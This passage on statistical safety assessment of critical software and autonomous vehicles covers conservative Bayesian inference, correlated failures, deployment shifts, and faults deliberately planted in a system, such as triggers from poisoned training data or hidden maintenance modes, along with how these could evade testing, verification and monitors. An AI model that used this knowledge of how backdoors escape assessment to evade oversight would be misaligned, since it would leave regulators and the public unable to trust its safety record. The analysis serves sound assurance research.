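The number of products, k, matters more than the length of their records. In a simplified version of the model, fifty products with 10,000 clean demands each reduce a 5% doubt to 0.05%, while ten products with a million each reduce it only to 2.1%, despite twenty times as many demands in total. Few companies have built fifty similar safety systems, but a component installed at many plants could provide a large k if the new plant is comparable to the others.

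The products must also be similar enough to count as draws from the same process. This is most plausible for a product line built by one team with the same tools, under similar budgets and deadlines, and less plausible for everything an industry has built to a given standard.

A single predecessor gives much less support. Even if the old system's pfd is known to be 10⁻⁴ and the assessor is 99% sure that its replacement is no worse, the formula of Littlewood and colleagues gives the replacement a worst-case expected pfd of about 0.01 before any testing, because of the assessor's 1% doubt.

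### Effective fault-freeness

The weaker substitute for fault-freeness is a pfd too small to matter over the period claimed. Bishop and colleagues call this "effective fault-freeness", and Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) call a similar idea "quasi-perfection" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. For example, a reactor protection system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ that faces two demands a year has a 99% chance of going fifty years without failing.

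Vehicle fleets face far more demands. A 99% chance of completing 350 million miles without a fatality requires a pfm of about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹, roughly 1/380 of the human rate. At its recent pace of 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo's fleet would cover that distance in under two years. The same 99% chance over ten years at that pace would require a pfm of 5 × 10⁻¹². An assessor who relies on effective fault-freeness must therefore state the period along with θ and justify a smaller pfm each time the period is extended. Bishop and colleagues expect the condition to hold for consumer vehicles only over very short periods at first, although continued simulation and verification might lengthen them.

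### Whether θ is more than an opinion

A critic could object that θ is just an opinion expressed as a number. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, go further and reject most statistical treatment of software failures. Their main objection is that a program rarely has the same chance of success every time it runs. For example, a program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would have worked for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. They also point out that DO-178C, the aviation software standard, warns against inferring a failure rate from the level of rigour used in development.

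They would rely instead on formal methods and on standards with a good record. When they wrote, about 27,000 commercial jets were in service, and they knew of no aircraft lost in passenger service because software developed to the previous version of the standard failed to implement its requirements. They consider the requirements themselves the weaker point. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software pushed the nose fully down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. Anyone assessing whether the system was free of faults would have to count that as a fault.

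The two sides disagree more about whether to state a number than about what counts as evidence. An assessor would support a value of θ with proofs and the history of earlier aircraft. A regulator who approves an aircraft on that evidence has in effect judged θ to be high enough, without stating a value.

Defenders of CBI accept that θ is a judgement but argue, as Littlewood and colleagues do, that the few beliefs the method needs are much easier to support than a full prior.

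With so few numbers, the parties can also vary each one to see how much it matters. Zhao and colleagues did this for their imaginary regulator, who starts with a 10% doubt that f reaches 0.9 and is more cautious than the licensee about the other beliefs too:

| Regulator's beliefs | Doubt that f reaches 0.9, after fifty clean products |
|---|---|
| As first stated, with s certainly below 0.0098 | 0.12% |
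| Chance that s is below 0.009 raised from 10% to 50% | 0.15% |
| Chance that f is between 0.9 and 0.99 raised from 10% to 50% | 0.24% |
| Chance that f is below 0.9 raised from 10% to 50% | 1.1% |
| Upper limit on s raised from 0.0098 to 0.098 | 11% |

The parties can therefore leave most of the numbers alone and argue about the upper limit on s. Varying the numbers shows that this disagreement matters but cannot settle it, and the limit is one of the hardest numbers to justify. Zhao and colleagues describe beliefs about s as a difficult problem that needs more work, and they present all these values only as illustrations.

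### The same grounds when someone may have planted a fault

All of this evidence was gathered with accidental faults in mind, and most of it is much weaker against a planted one.

In the model of earlier systems, a product with a planted fault is faulty but passes its n demands, so it counts towards s. A regulator who is certain that s is below 0.0098 is therefore certain that fewer than one product in a hundred contains a planted fault. The fifty clean records do not support that certainty, because products with planted faults would have clean records too. With the looser limit of 0.098, the regulator's final doubt is 11%, slightly higher than the initial doubt.

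The new system may not be a random draw from the company's products either. An attacker chooses which system to target, perhaps because it will go into more vehicles than anything the company has built before. Fifty products that nobody attacked are therefore poor evidence that a targeted system is free of faults.

Good process mainly protects against mistakes by people who are trying to follow it. An insider can complete every required step and still add the mislabelled stop signs to the training data. Restricting who can change the training data would lower π, the probability that someone has planted a fault, but would not justify a higher θ.

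Whether a system is effectively fault-free depends on how often each input occurs in normal use. A vehicle that misreads only stop signs with yellow squares on them may have a negligible pfm until someone starts adding them to signs.

Formal verification gives the strongest evidence against a planted fault, because a proof that covers every input also covers triggers nobody has thought of. Daniels and Tudor, who warn that malicious "Easter eggs" evade statistical modelling, report a 2018 trial with 48 errors seeded in the requirements and designs of six automotive functions. Human reviewers, users of a commercial tool and users of a formal verification tool made by Tudor's company each found all 48, and the formal tool also revealed one that nobody had seeded. The result is encouraging, but someone planting a malicious fault would try to put it where the verifiers would not look.

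A proof about a monitor's braking rule may not cover the lidar software that supplies the distances, so a fault could be planted there. An attacker could also alter the program after the proof, or tamper with the tools that convert it into the version installed on the vehicle. The assessor therefore needs evidence that the installed component is the one the verifiers checked. An attacker who corrupted both the main system and the monitor could also invalidate the A(1 − θ) bound. The bound assumes that demands arrive regardless of whether the monitor is faulty, but this attacker could choose the demand.

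Even an untampered, fault-free monitor protects only against the hazards it was designed for. If the vision system misclassifies a marked stop sign as a speed limit sign, a monitor that brakes for obstacles has none to detect until another vehicle crosses the junction, when it may be too late to stop.

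## Checking that demands are independent and that testing matches use

The formulas for accidental faults assume that the outcome of each demand has no bearing on the next and that the demands in service will resemble those in the test. An assessor should check both assumptions, because if either is wrong, a long record without failures may be much weaker evidence than it seems.

### Failures and successes that cluster

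Independence is a reasonable assumption for a reactor protection system that seldom receives a demand and resets in between, but it is less reasonable for a vehicle. Heavy rain lasts for many miles, so a vehicle that makes a mistake because of rain is likely to make another soon. A failure can also corrupt a program's internal state, so that it keeps failing until someone restarts it. Successes cluster for similar reasons. For example, a vehicle may drive a long way without trouble during a dry summer.

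Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, represent clustering with a model that J. Klotz published in 1973. It has two unknowns: the pfd, x, and the probability that a failure follows a failure, λ. For the pfd to stay at x throughout, the probability of a failure straight after a success must be (1 − λ)x / (1 − x). A record of n demands without a failure then has probability

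(1 − x) · [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ = x, a failure is no more likely after a failure than at any other time, and the expression reduces to the i.i.d. formula, (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is larger, failures come in runs, with long stretches of success between them. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ has a 0.0045% chance of handling 100,000 independent demands without a failure. With λ = 0.9, the runs average ten failures and the chance rises to 37%, and with λ = 0.99 it rises to 90%.

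At λ = 1 the expression in square brackets equals 1, so the probability of a clean record is 1 − x, regardless of the test's length. For a pfd of 10⁻⁴, this probability is 99.99%. Such a system fails either on every demand or on none, so demands after the first add no information.

Few assessors would believe that λ is 1, but many could not rule out some clustering. Salako and Zhao therefore ask for a complete prior for the pfd, the probability that outcomes are positively correlated (λ above x), written here as δ, and the probability that they are negatively correlated (λ below x). The assessor does not specify how strong the correlation would be, so the worst-case prior uses the most damaging strength. It sets λ to 1 for systems that miss the target, which makes a clean record easy to achieve, and to 0 for systems that meet the target, which makes a clean record slightly harder to achieve.

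Their example has a target pfd of 10⁻⁴ and three assessors, each with a 5% doubt in either direction. The three priors for the pfd are Beta distributions, a standard family of curves for unknown probabilities. All have a mean of 10⁻⁴, but the prior confidence that the system meets the target is 60%, 63% or 83%. In every case the conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero, while the i.i.d. calculation climbs to certainty. For the assessor who starts at 63%, their theorem gives approximately these values:

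| Failure-free demands | Confidence, i.i.d. assumption | Conservative confidence, 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 86% | 79% |
| 22,000 | 96% | 83% (the peak) |
| 100,000 | 99.998% | 65% |
| 1 million | over 99.999% | 17% |
| 10 million | over 99.999% | 2% |

The decline happens because a system that merely meets the target is unlikely to handle so many demands without a failure. With a pfd of 10⁻⁵ and independent failures, it has about a 0.005% chance of handling a million demands without one. A system with a pfd just above 10⁻⁴ and λ = 1 has a 99.99% chance. However small a probability the assessor initially gave the second system, that system eventually becomes the better explanation of the failure-free record.

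In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found the same pattern using a model that distinguishes two kinds of failure and lets the chance of each depend on the previous outcome. Confidence rose and then fell to zero for every assessor with any doubt about the i.i.d. assumption. It stayed close to the i.i.d. result for longer when the assessor had less doubt and stronger prior confidence in the engineering goal.

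Negative correlation hardly matters when failures are rare, because spacing them out barely changes the chance of seeing none. Testers might cause such correlation by mixing very hard demands with easy ones, so that a failure usually has successes on either side. For a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and 100,000 demands, moving from independence to λ = 0 lowers the probability of seeing no failures by only about 0.1% of its value.

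The assessor should therefore concentrate on δ. Two ordinary problems could produce a suspiciously long run of successes. The test demands may be easier than real ones, or the check on the answers may be missing failures. The assessor can investigate both, and evidence that rules them out lowers δ. Once confidence has peaked, lowering δ strengthens the claim more than further testing does.

The decline applies to a claim about the pfd, and might be smaller for a different claim. If λ is exactly 1, a system that succeeds once will never fail in the same run of demands. Its pfd misses the target only because the first demand might have failed. Salako and Zhao suggest studying whether predictions of future failure-free operation are less affected by doubts about independence. But if λ is slightly below 1, a system could pass the whole test and then begin a long run of failures in service.

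### Why possible fault-freeness helps

Salako and Zhao reported as a preliminary finding that the conservative and i.i.d. results agree much better when the assessor gives some probability to fault-freeness. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, their follow-up, works this case out. If θ is the probability of fault-freeness and δ is less than 1 − θ, the least favourable confidence in a bound p after n failure-free demands is

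θ / [θ + (1 − θ − δ)(1 − p)ⁿ + δ(1 − p)]

The middle term in the denominator represents faulty systems with independent failures, and testing shrinks it towards zero. The last term represents systems with λ = 1 and does not depend on n. Confidence therefore rises with every success but levels off at θ / [θ + δ(1 − p)]. An assessor who is 70% sure that the system is fault-free and has a 5% doubt about clustering can reach 93.3% confidence, or 98.6% if the doubt is only 1%. If δ is as large as 1 − θ, testing adds practically nothing.

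Confidence no longer collapses if the system may be fault-free, because a fault-free system can handle any number of demands without failing. It still explains the record well when every system with a small positive pfd has become an unlikely explanation. After 100,000 failure-free demands, with an engineering goal of 10⁻⁵ instead of fault-freeness, the 99% confidence bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ under the i.i.d. assumption, but a 0.35% doubt about clustering weakens it to 0.1. If the system may be fault-free, with θ = 0.7, the same doubt weakens the bound only from about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 4.4 × 10⁻⁵.

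A few failures can also remove the problem. A system with λ = 1 would never produce both a failure and a success, so a single isolated failure rules it out. If a very long run of successes follows, confidence can approach certainty. This is of little use to the operator of a protection system, who would withdraw the system after a failure. It also depends on the initial doubt being small. If δ is at least as large as θ, isolated failures leave the conservative confidence at zero however many successes follow.

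The Klotz model is still a simplification, because the correlation stays constant and each outcome depends directly only on the one before. It therefore can't represent a winter that makes failures more likely for three months, or a software update that removes one fault and adds another. Changes like these, in the conditions of use or in the system, need a different calculation.

### A new city or a new version

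Suppose a vehicle has driven a miles in City A and b miles in City B, all without a fatality, and its developer wants to deploy it in City B. Zhao and colleagues again ask the assessor for θ and ε, now for City A, and also for φ, the assessor's probability that the vehicle's pfm in City B is no higher than in City A. The same theorem covers a software update, with the old version in place of City A and the new version in place of City B.

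The worst-case prior for the claim that the pfm in City B is at most p has three possibilities:

- With probability θ + φ − 1, the pfm is ε in both cities.
- With probability 1 − θ, it is just above p in both.
- With probability 1 − φ, it is as low as it can possibly be in City A but just above p in City B.

In the third case the vehicle's chance of a clean record in City A is practically 1. Writing G for (θ + φ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵃ⁺ᵇ, the least favourable confidence is then

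G / [G + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵃ⁺ᵇ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵇ]

Miles in City A do not reduce the last term. If φ = 1, that term disappears and miles in either city count equally. If θ + φ is 1 or less, the confidence is zero.

With θ = 0.9 and a goal of one hundredth of the human fatality rate, 69 million fatality-free miles in a single city gave 95% confidence that the vehicle was at least as safe there as human drivers. If the assessor has a doubt of only 0.01 about the move to City B, those miles support 93.9% confidence there, and the vehicle must drive about 19 million fatality-free miles in City B to get back to 95%. With a doubt of 0.2, the confidence is 74% and the vehicle needs around 170 million miles in City B.

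That last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed to assess City B from scratch, because the from-scratch assessment requires the assessor to be 90% sure that the vehicle meets its goal there. An assessor who believes only that City B is probably no worse than City A may not be that sure. Zhao and colleagues advise comparing the two results without simply discarding what is known about City A.

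More success in the first city can even lower confidence in the second. Zhao and colleagues call this region "too good to be true". The formula gives the following confidence in City B before the vehicle has driven there at all:

| Fatality-free miles in City A | φ = 0.99 | φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 70% |
| 69 million | 94% | 74% |
| 360 million | 98.6% | 77% |
| 10 billion | 97% | 54% |
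| 30 billion | 77% | 12% |
| 100 billion | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

A vehicle that exactly met its goal would probably have had a fatality within 10 billion miles. A perfect record over that distance therefore suggests that City A suits the vehicle unusually well, so the record is poor evidence about City B. This effect is small at the distances fleets have driven so far. The second column matters more in practice, because confidence there never exceeds 77% without driving in City B.

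The version-change form of the theorem applies to a fleet like Waymo's. Suppose its 271 million miles contained no fatality and a new version drove the last 50 million. If the assessor is 99% sure that the update made the vehicle no worse, confidence in parity is 98.7%, compared with 99.4% for an unchanged vehicle. If the assessor is only 90% sure, confidence falls to 92.5%, which is lower than the 94% an assessor could claim from the last 50 million miles alone, given θ = 0.9 for the new version itself. The old miles therefore add confidence only when someone can show that the update is very unlikely to have made the vehicle worse.

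### Different driving conditions

Even within one city, a mile on an empty road at noon is a weaker test than a mile in heavy traffic at night. Developers therefore tie safety claims to an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions in which the vehicle may drive. The share of miles driven in each condition can still change. Popov (2025) calls models with a single pfm, including CBI, black-box models and objects in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that they ignore such changes.

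The alternative is a "white-box" model with a separate pfm for each operating condition. The overall pfm is the average of these, weighted by the share of miles in each condition. The assessor states a prior for each pfm and another for the shares. Accident-free miles in a condition lower the estimate of its pfm but also raise the estimate of how often the vehicle will meet that condition.

Popov's main example has five conditions, the worst of which has an expected pfm of 0.0066 and an expected share of 10%. The vehicles then drive 500 miles without an accident, 127 of them in the worst condition. That condition's expected pfm falls to 0.0047, but its expected share rises to 23%. The overall expected pfm, calculated from these priors and mileages, rises from 0.0023 to 0.0025, so the assessor should be less confident than before the drive.

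This conclusion depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future use. If the developer deliberately sent vehicles into difficult conditions, the 23% reflects the test plan and is weak evidence of what customers will do. Had the assessor kept the original shares, the expected pfm would have fallen to just under 0.0020. Unless the test copied normal use, an assessor should therefore estimate the shares from the intended service and use the test miles only to estimate the pfm in each condition.

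Popov also compared the confidence that each method gives after the 500 miles:

| Bound on pfm | Before testing | Black-box, complete prior | CBI, as Popov calculates it | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| 0.002 | 41% | 56% | 54% | 36% |
| 0.003 | 82% | 91% | 93% | 76% |

The CBI figure in the last row is suspect because a worst-case result cannot exceed the result from a complete prior that fits the same beliefs. The cause is that, for the bounds of 0.002 and 0.003, Popov placed the whole 41% or 82% at a pfm of 0.001, although the prior gives only 2.8% to values that low. When the calculation is redone with that probability at the bound itself, where the worst-case prior would put it, CBI leaves the confidence at 41% and 82%. These values are below the black-box ones, as they should be, but still above the white-box ones, so Popov's main point holds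 by a smaller margin.

Salako and Muhammad accept that CBI can be more optimistic than a white-box model, but they argue that it would have been conservative here too if the calculation had included the operating conditions. They had noted before that CBI's conservatism is relative, and they say that an assessor who knows about the conditions but leaves them out has not used all the evidence.

A white-box model also needs assumptions. Popov treats the pfms in different conditions as independent, so a million clean miles in rain don't change the estimate for snow. A black-box model treats a clean mile in one condition as if it had been driven in all of them. The real dependence is presumably somewhere between these extremes, because one design fault can cause accidents in several conditions. Popov acknowledges this and leaves the choice of a realistic dependence to later work.

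*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) estimates the pfm in each condition from the whole fleet's miles and accidents, and estimates how each vehicle's driving is divided among the conditions from that vehicle's own history. A claim that is true for the fleet on average may be false for a vehicle that spends most of its time in the worst condition. In the five-condition example, a vehicle that never left that condition would have nearly twice the fleet's expected pfm. With separate estimates for each vehicle, the manufacturer could warn or recall the affected vehicles without stopping the others.

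### Records that omit the type of failure

A record can also omit differences between failures. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. Many logs would record either one only as a failure.

When there are no failures, lacking a record of failure types makes no difference. An assessor with 90% prior confidence in a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ needs the same number of failure-free decisions to reach 95% confidence either way.

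After one failure, conservative assessors reach different results depending on whether they know its type. An acceptable monitor might make nearly all its errors by intervening too often, in which case it would hardly ever miss a danger. If the failure was a missed danger, an assessor who knows this has to allow for that possibility. An assessor who does not know the type cannot do so, and therefore ends up more confident.

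In one case, the monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor who knows which type of failure occurred, and assumes that neither type can have a probability below 10⁻¹⁵, needs about 10¹³ more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. An assessor who doesn't know the type needs roughly a thousandth as many. If the assessor can't rule out that an acceptable monitor would never make one of the two types of error, a single failure of known type reduces the conservative confidence to zero, and no later success can restore it.

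If the log does not record the types of two failures, the assessor calculates the worst case for two missed dangers, for two needless interventions and for one of each, and reports the lowest result. Salako and Muhammad prove that this result is never more optimistic than the one from the untyped record. Better logs are preferable because the lowest of the three results may well be zero.

### When someone chooses the demand

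Some of the worst cases above resemble a system with a planted fault. A system with λ = 1 has almost the same chance of a clean record after a billion demands as after one. A vehicle can be nearly perfect in City A and unacceptable in City B. In both cases the assessor learns little about the danger from a clean record, as with a fault that causes no failures until its trigger appears. The levelling-off in the Klotz model with possible fault-freeness is the closest parallel, and putting a planted fault in the prior gives a formula of much the same shape.

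None of these models, however, represents a person who decides when failures occur. In the Klotz model, x and λ stay fixed, so the system has the same pfd during the test as afterwards. Someone who waits for the vehicle to pass its assessment before putting yellow squares on stop signs deliberately makes the pfd higher in use than it was during the test.

The two-environment theorem allows the pfm to change, and City B could stand for the period after approval. But under the theorem, every clean mile in City B counts as evidence that the pfm there is low. If the attacker has not yet acted, those miles are no better evidence than the ones in City A.

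An assessor could add marked stop signs to Popov's model as a sixth operating condition, but the estimated risk from the planted fault would then fall just because nobody had put up a marked sign yet. Suppose the assessor gives this condition an initial share of 1 in 101 and leaves the other five in their original proportions. After 500 miles without a marked sign, the updated share is 1 in 601, and the estimated risk from the planted fault has fallen to about a sixth of its initial value.

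## Whether a planted fault has a failure rate

Past frequency is a reasonable guide to how often vehicles will meet snow, but a doubtful guide to how often someone will deliberately create a condition when it suits them. In 2015, engineers who assess industrial safety software used a real case to argue about whether a planted fault has a failure rate.

### A maintenance mode behind one number

Rainer Faller came across software for critical operations on a 32-bit processor, whose developers had built in an undocumented debugging and maintenance mode. In this mode, various safety functions did not work, and normal inputs could make the software behave dangerously. The software entered the mode only if it received one particular 32-bit number. The developers may have meant no harm, but the mode is still a planted fault because they added it deliberately and it has no effect until triggered.

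Ladkin (2015), in *Example of a Safety-Critical Element With Deliberately Unreliable Function*, asked how such software would fare in a purely statistical assessment. He assumed that it works perfectly outside the maintenance mode, always violates its safety requirements inside it, and receives every 32-bit number with equal probability. There are 2³² such numbers, so the chance that any one input is the trigger is about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which Ladkin rounds to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). Ladkin took the limit for the most demanding, SIL 4, to be 10⁻⁸ and concluded that the software satisfies it.

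This comparison mixes two units. Ladkin assumed software in continuous or frequent use, for which the limit of 10⁻⁸ applies per hour, as a table that Daniels and Tudor reproduce from the standard makes clear. The figure of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ is per input. To get an hourly rate, we have to multiply it by the number of inputs an hour, and the result passes 10⁻⁸ at about 43:

| Random inputs | Chance per hour of meeting the number | Highest level whose limit it meets |
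|---|---|---|
| 1 an hour | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 4 |
| 1 a minute | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | SIL 3 |
| 1 a second | 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |
| 10 a second | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| 1,000 a second | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | none |

Flight control software handles at least ten inputs a second, and at that rate Ladkin's example would only just qualify for SIL 1, the lowest level. His conclusion would hold for a system that acts on occasional demands and reads one random number each time, because the SIL 4 limit for such a system is 10⁻⁴ per demand.

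The table counts only entries into the mode. If the software then stayed in it for an hour while receiving ten inputs a second, each entry would cause about 36,000 wrong responses in a row. The i.i.d. assumption rules out such clustered failures. Ladkin avoids the problem by assuming that an assessor can treat the software as if it kept no memory between inputs.

A longer trigger would give the software a much lower calculated failure rate. With a 64-bit trigger and ten random inputs a second, the chance of activating the fault is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, far below any limit in the standard. A malicious developer could meet any numerical target by making the trigger long enough, and someone who knew the number could use the fault just as easily.

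Ladkin did not think anyone should use the software, whatever its SIL. He saw a strong reason to reject software whose designers made its safety functions fail in certain circumstances. He pointed to the Morris worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. The email program Sendmail had a debugging option that gave its developers privileged remote access. Some commercial vendors shipped copies with the option switched on, and the worm used it to spread.

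### Someone who knows the number

Ladkin presented Faller's case to the System Safety mailing list in January 2015 and asked whether an assessor could accept such software as a "black box" on statistical evidence. Boulanger (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW With Deliberate Unreliability for a SIL requirement*, replied that statistical evidence is impossible for any software, because the faults are there and failures will appear.

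Ladkin (2015), in *Statistical Assessment of SW*, answered with a short proof of Butler and Finelli's point that random inputs make the failures of an unchanging program random. The probability of failure therefore depends on the distribution of inputs, and Ladkin complained that IEC 61508 never mentions that distribution. If the only input with nonzero probability is one that causes failure, the program is certain to fail.

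That extreme case describes someone who knows the number and decides to send it. If this person makes a fraction a of all inputs equal to the trigger and the rest are random, the probability of failure per input is

a + (1 − a) / 2³²

The first term can be anything from 0 to 1, while the second is never more than 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even one deliberate use a year is a rate of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 11,400 times the SIL 4 limit. For the rate to stay within that limit, an assessor would have to believe the chance of anyone sending the number in a given year was below about 1 in 11,400.

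Several people on the list made the same point without calculations. Martyn Thomas wrote that the assumptions behind such an analysis would probably be invalid in a hostile environment. Ladkin agreed that "the analysis is moot" if people can skew the distribution of inputs and one expects them to. David Mentré said that an attacker would systematically use the software's weakest point, such as the special input in this example.

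Nick Tudor, who later co-wrote the critique with Daniels, explained that the aviation standard handles such a mode without statistics. Developers have to show that nobody can activate it unintentionally. This is stricter than requiring a low failure rate, but it does not cover deliberate activation.

Heath Raftery took the opposite view. He argued that anyone who treats software as a black box must assume that it contains bugs and perhaps a deliberate disabling mode. If the operating record shows that the safety functions keep working in the intended environment, he considered the existence of the mode "moot". Ladkin used the same word for the opposite conclusion. Which of them is right depends on how the trigger reaches the software.

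### Three ways a trigger can arrive

Ordinary use may trigger a planted fault by accident at some low but steady rate, as in Ladkin's calculation with random numbers. Raftery is then right, because the fault behaves like any accidental one. Ladkin (2022) agrees in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that if trigger sequences occur naturally at random, the usual statistical models already include the failures they cause. Operation can also reveal the fault. About 12.9 billion random inputs give a 95% chance of meeting the trigger number at least once. At ten inputs a second, this would take one copy of the software 41 years, or 100 copies about five months.

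Real inputs are almost never uniformly distributed, as Ladkin told the list. A sensor might repeat the same few thousand readings. Operation will probably reveal the trigger within days if it is among those readings, and will never reveal it otherwise. A developer who wanted to keep the maintenance mode from starting by accident would naturally choose a number that no sensor produces. The true failure rate in ordinary use may therefore be zero, and the figure of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ comes only from assuming uniform inputs.

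The danger is that ordinary use may change. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a customer who receives a long operating record from a supplier. The record leaves out the maintenance mode because nobody thinks of maintenance as normal operation. The customer's application has the same distribution of inputs as the record, except that it occasionally produces the combination that starts this mode, and the software fails every time. Even 300 million failure-free hours, enough for 95% confidence in the SIL 4 limit, would not have revealed the problem. They conclude that past and future inputs must be identically distributed, not just similarly distributed.

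Some inputs are easy to overlook. Ladkin recounts an experiment in which a ship's radar stopped working when the ship sailed through an area of jammed GPS signals. The manufacturer said that the radar did not use GPS, but one small component relied on GPS timing signals. Derek Jones called the distribution of inputs the "elephant in the room" and gave the example of software that is tested thoroughly with English text but fails miserably on other languages.

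A date can also trigger a planted fault, without anyone having to send an input. The leap-year program that Daniels and Tudor describe fails on 29 February, and a malicious developer could just as easily choose a date a year after approval. Ladkin answers that every future date lies outside the observed operational profile, so a clean record supports no useful conclusion about how the program will behave then. He recommends separating out the date-dependent part of a program and analysing its code instead. If a fleet had such a fault, the chance of failure would be zero until the date and then close to one in every vehicle at once, so an average rate would describe neither period.

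Some planted faults are triggered on purpose, by someone who knows the trigger and decides whether and when to use it. That decision may depend on things an assessor would like to use as evidence, such as the end of testing or the size of the fleet. Raftery's argument fails here because the record describes an environment in which nobody has yet chosen to act. This group includes the yellow square on the stop sign, and Faller's number if a hostile employee knows it. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) notes that a malicious insider could use the maintenance mode to stop the critical function almost continually, but leaves the problem outside the paper's scope.

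A planted fault that responds to a yellow mark on a stop sign can be triggered in three ways. A yellow sticker might land on a sign by chance, a town might adopt signs with yellow corners, or an attacker might put yellow squares on signs. Failure-free miles can put an upper bound only on the first of these risks.

IEC 61508 leaves a similar gap. The 2010 edition requires developers to consider malevolent action when they identify hazards, and recommends a security threats analysis if such action is reasonably foreseeable. But *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* points out that the 2010 edition requires no specific protective measures. Voting on the third edition of Part 7, which covers statistical evaluation, closed on 13 November 2026. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, this edition revises the guidance on operating records but still has no binding requirements on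 malevolent action beyond the analysis of hazards and risks. Ladkin, who helped to rewrite that guidance, complained in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* (2022) that the draft omitted cybersecurity almost completely.

### Measuring effort instead of time

If hours and miles are the wrong units for deliberate failures, something else might serve. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed the effort an attacker spends, which can include money, time, skill and experience. A system can run indefinitely without a security breach if nobody attacks it, so time in operation says little about how well it would resist. They define a security function

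R(e) = P(E > e)

where E is the effort needed for the next breach. R(e) is then the probability that the system withstands an attack on which someone spends effort e. It corresponds to the probability of surviving a given number of demands.

With this measure, the result for Faller's software depends on who is trying to start the mode. If an outsider knows that the mode exists but not which number starts it, and tries each number once, R(e) is 1 − e/2³² after e tries. At a thousand tries a second, the search would take 25 days on average and 50 at most. For the developer who chose the number, R(e) is zero after one try. A third person might get the number by bribing the developer, in which case the effort is the size of the bribe.

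The outsider could find the number by searching on another copy of the system, then send it to the real plant once. Littlewood and colleagues count what an attacker learns from such a copy as part of the attacker's effort. The plant's record would be clean until the number arrived, as it would be with the developer or the briber. A 64-bit number would lengthen the outsider's search to as much as 585 million years, but would not slow the developer or the briber.

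Considering the attacker's effort also shows why many copies of a system may give little protection. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, consider the internet's 13 root name servers. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of guessing one. If all 13 contain the same back door, attacking the rest after the first takes hardly any extra effort. A fleet of vehicles running identical software is like the servers with the same back door, although an attacker who uses stickers would still have to put them up.

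Littlewood and colleagues, however, found the measure hard to apply to planted faults. The attacker spends nearly all the effort on getting the fault into the product, before the operational system exists, and triggering it later is likely to be trivial. They call time of use "meaningless" in this case. They thought it might be possible to model how such faults get in, but modelling how people trigger them looked difficult. They suggested separately estimating the probability that a system is free of malicious planted faults, as a measure of how secure its development was. This probability is 1 − π, where π is the probability that someone has planted a fault. They then set such faults aside for the rest of the paper.

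A regulator would still need to convert effort back into time, because the probability that a fleet survives the next five years depends on both how much effort each kind of attack takes and how much effort people will spend in those years. Littlewood and colleagues deal only with the effort an attack takes, partly because the effort people will spend is hard to find out and varies widely between applications.

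### Whether an attacker's choice can have a probability

Many security specialists doubt that probability applies to attacks at all, because there seems to be nothing random about a person carrying out a plan. Mentré raised this kind of objection on the mailing list. He doubted that inputs follow a random process when an attacker can pick the worst one every time.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that this repeats an old mistake about software. Engineers used to say that software failures were "systematic" and so could not be described with probabilities, much as Boulanger did. In both cases, they argue, the word describes how a fault leads to a failure, not what the system's owner knows about when the failure will come. The attacker may know the date of the attack, but the owner doesn't, and a probability can express the owner's uncertainty.

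On this view, two people can properly give different probabilities to the same event. Littlewood and colleagues point out that an attacker has complete control over which attacks to try but only partial knowledge of the system, while an owner may know the system well but have no idea what the attacker will do. Their probabilities are unlikely to agree.

Ladkin's proof relies on the same idea. He argues that the inputs to a locomotive's control system are random because its designer does not know which route it will run on or where the ice will be, which is enough "if you are a Bayesian". A designer who doesn't know what a saboteur will do is in a similar position. Ladkin is still right to agree with Thomas, because the calculation for Faller's software assumes that future inputs will be distributed like past ones. An attacker makes that assumption false, but the designer can still assign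 a probability to the attack.

A better objection is that such a probability is unstable. An attack may become more likely once the operator stops checking for it, whereas ice does not become more likely because the operator has stopped gritting the track. Littlewood and colleagues accept much of this, noting that attackers give up on methods that fail and invent new ones, so security never has the fixed operational profile that reliability calculations assume. They add that the difference may matter less to the owner, who in either case just sees inputs he had not thought of.

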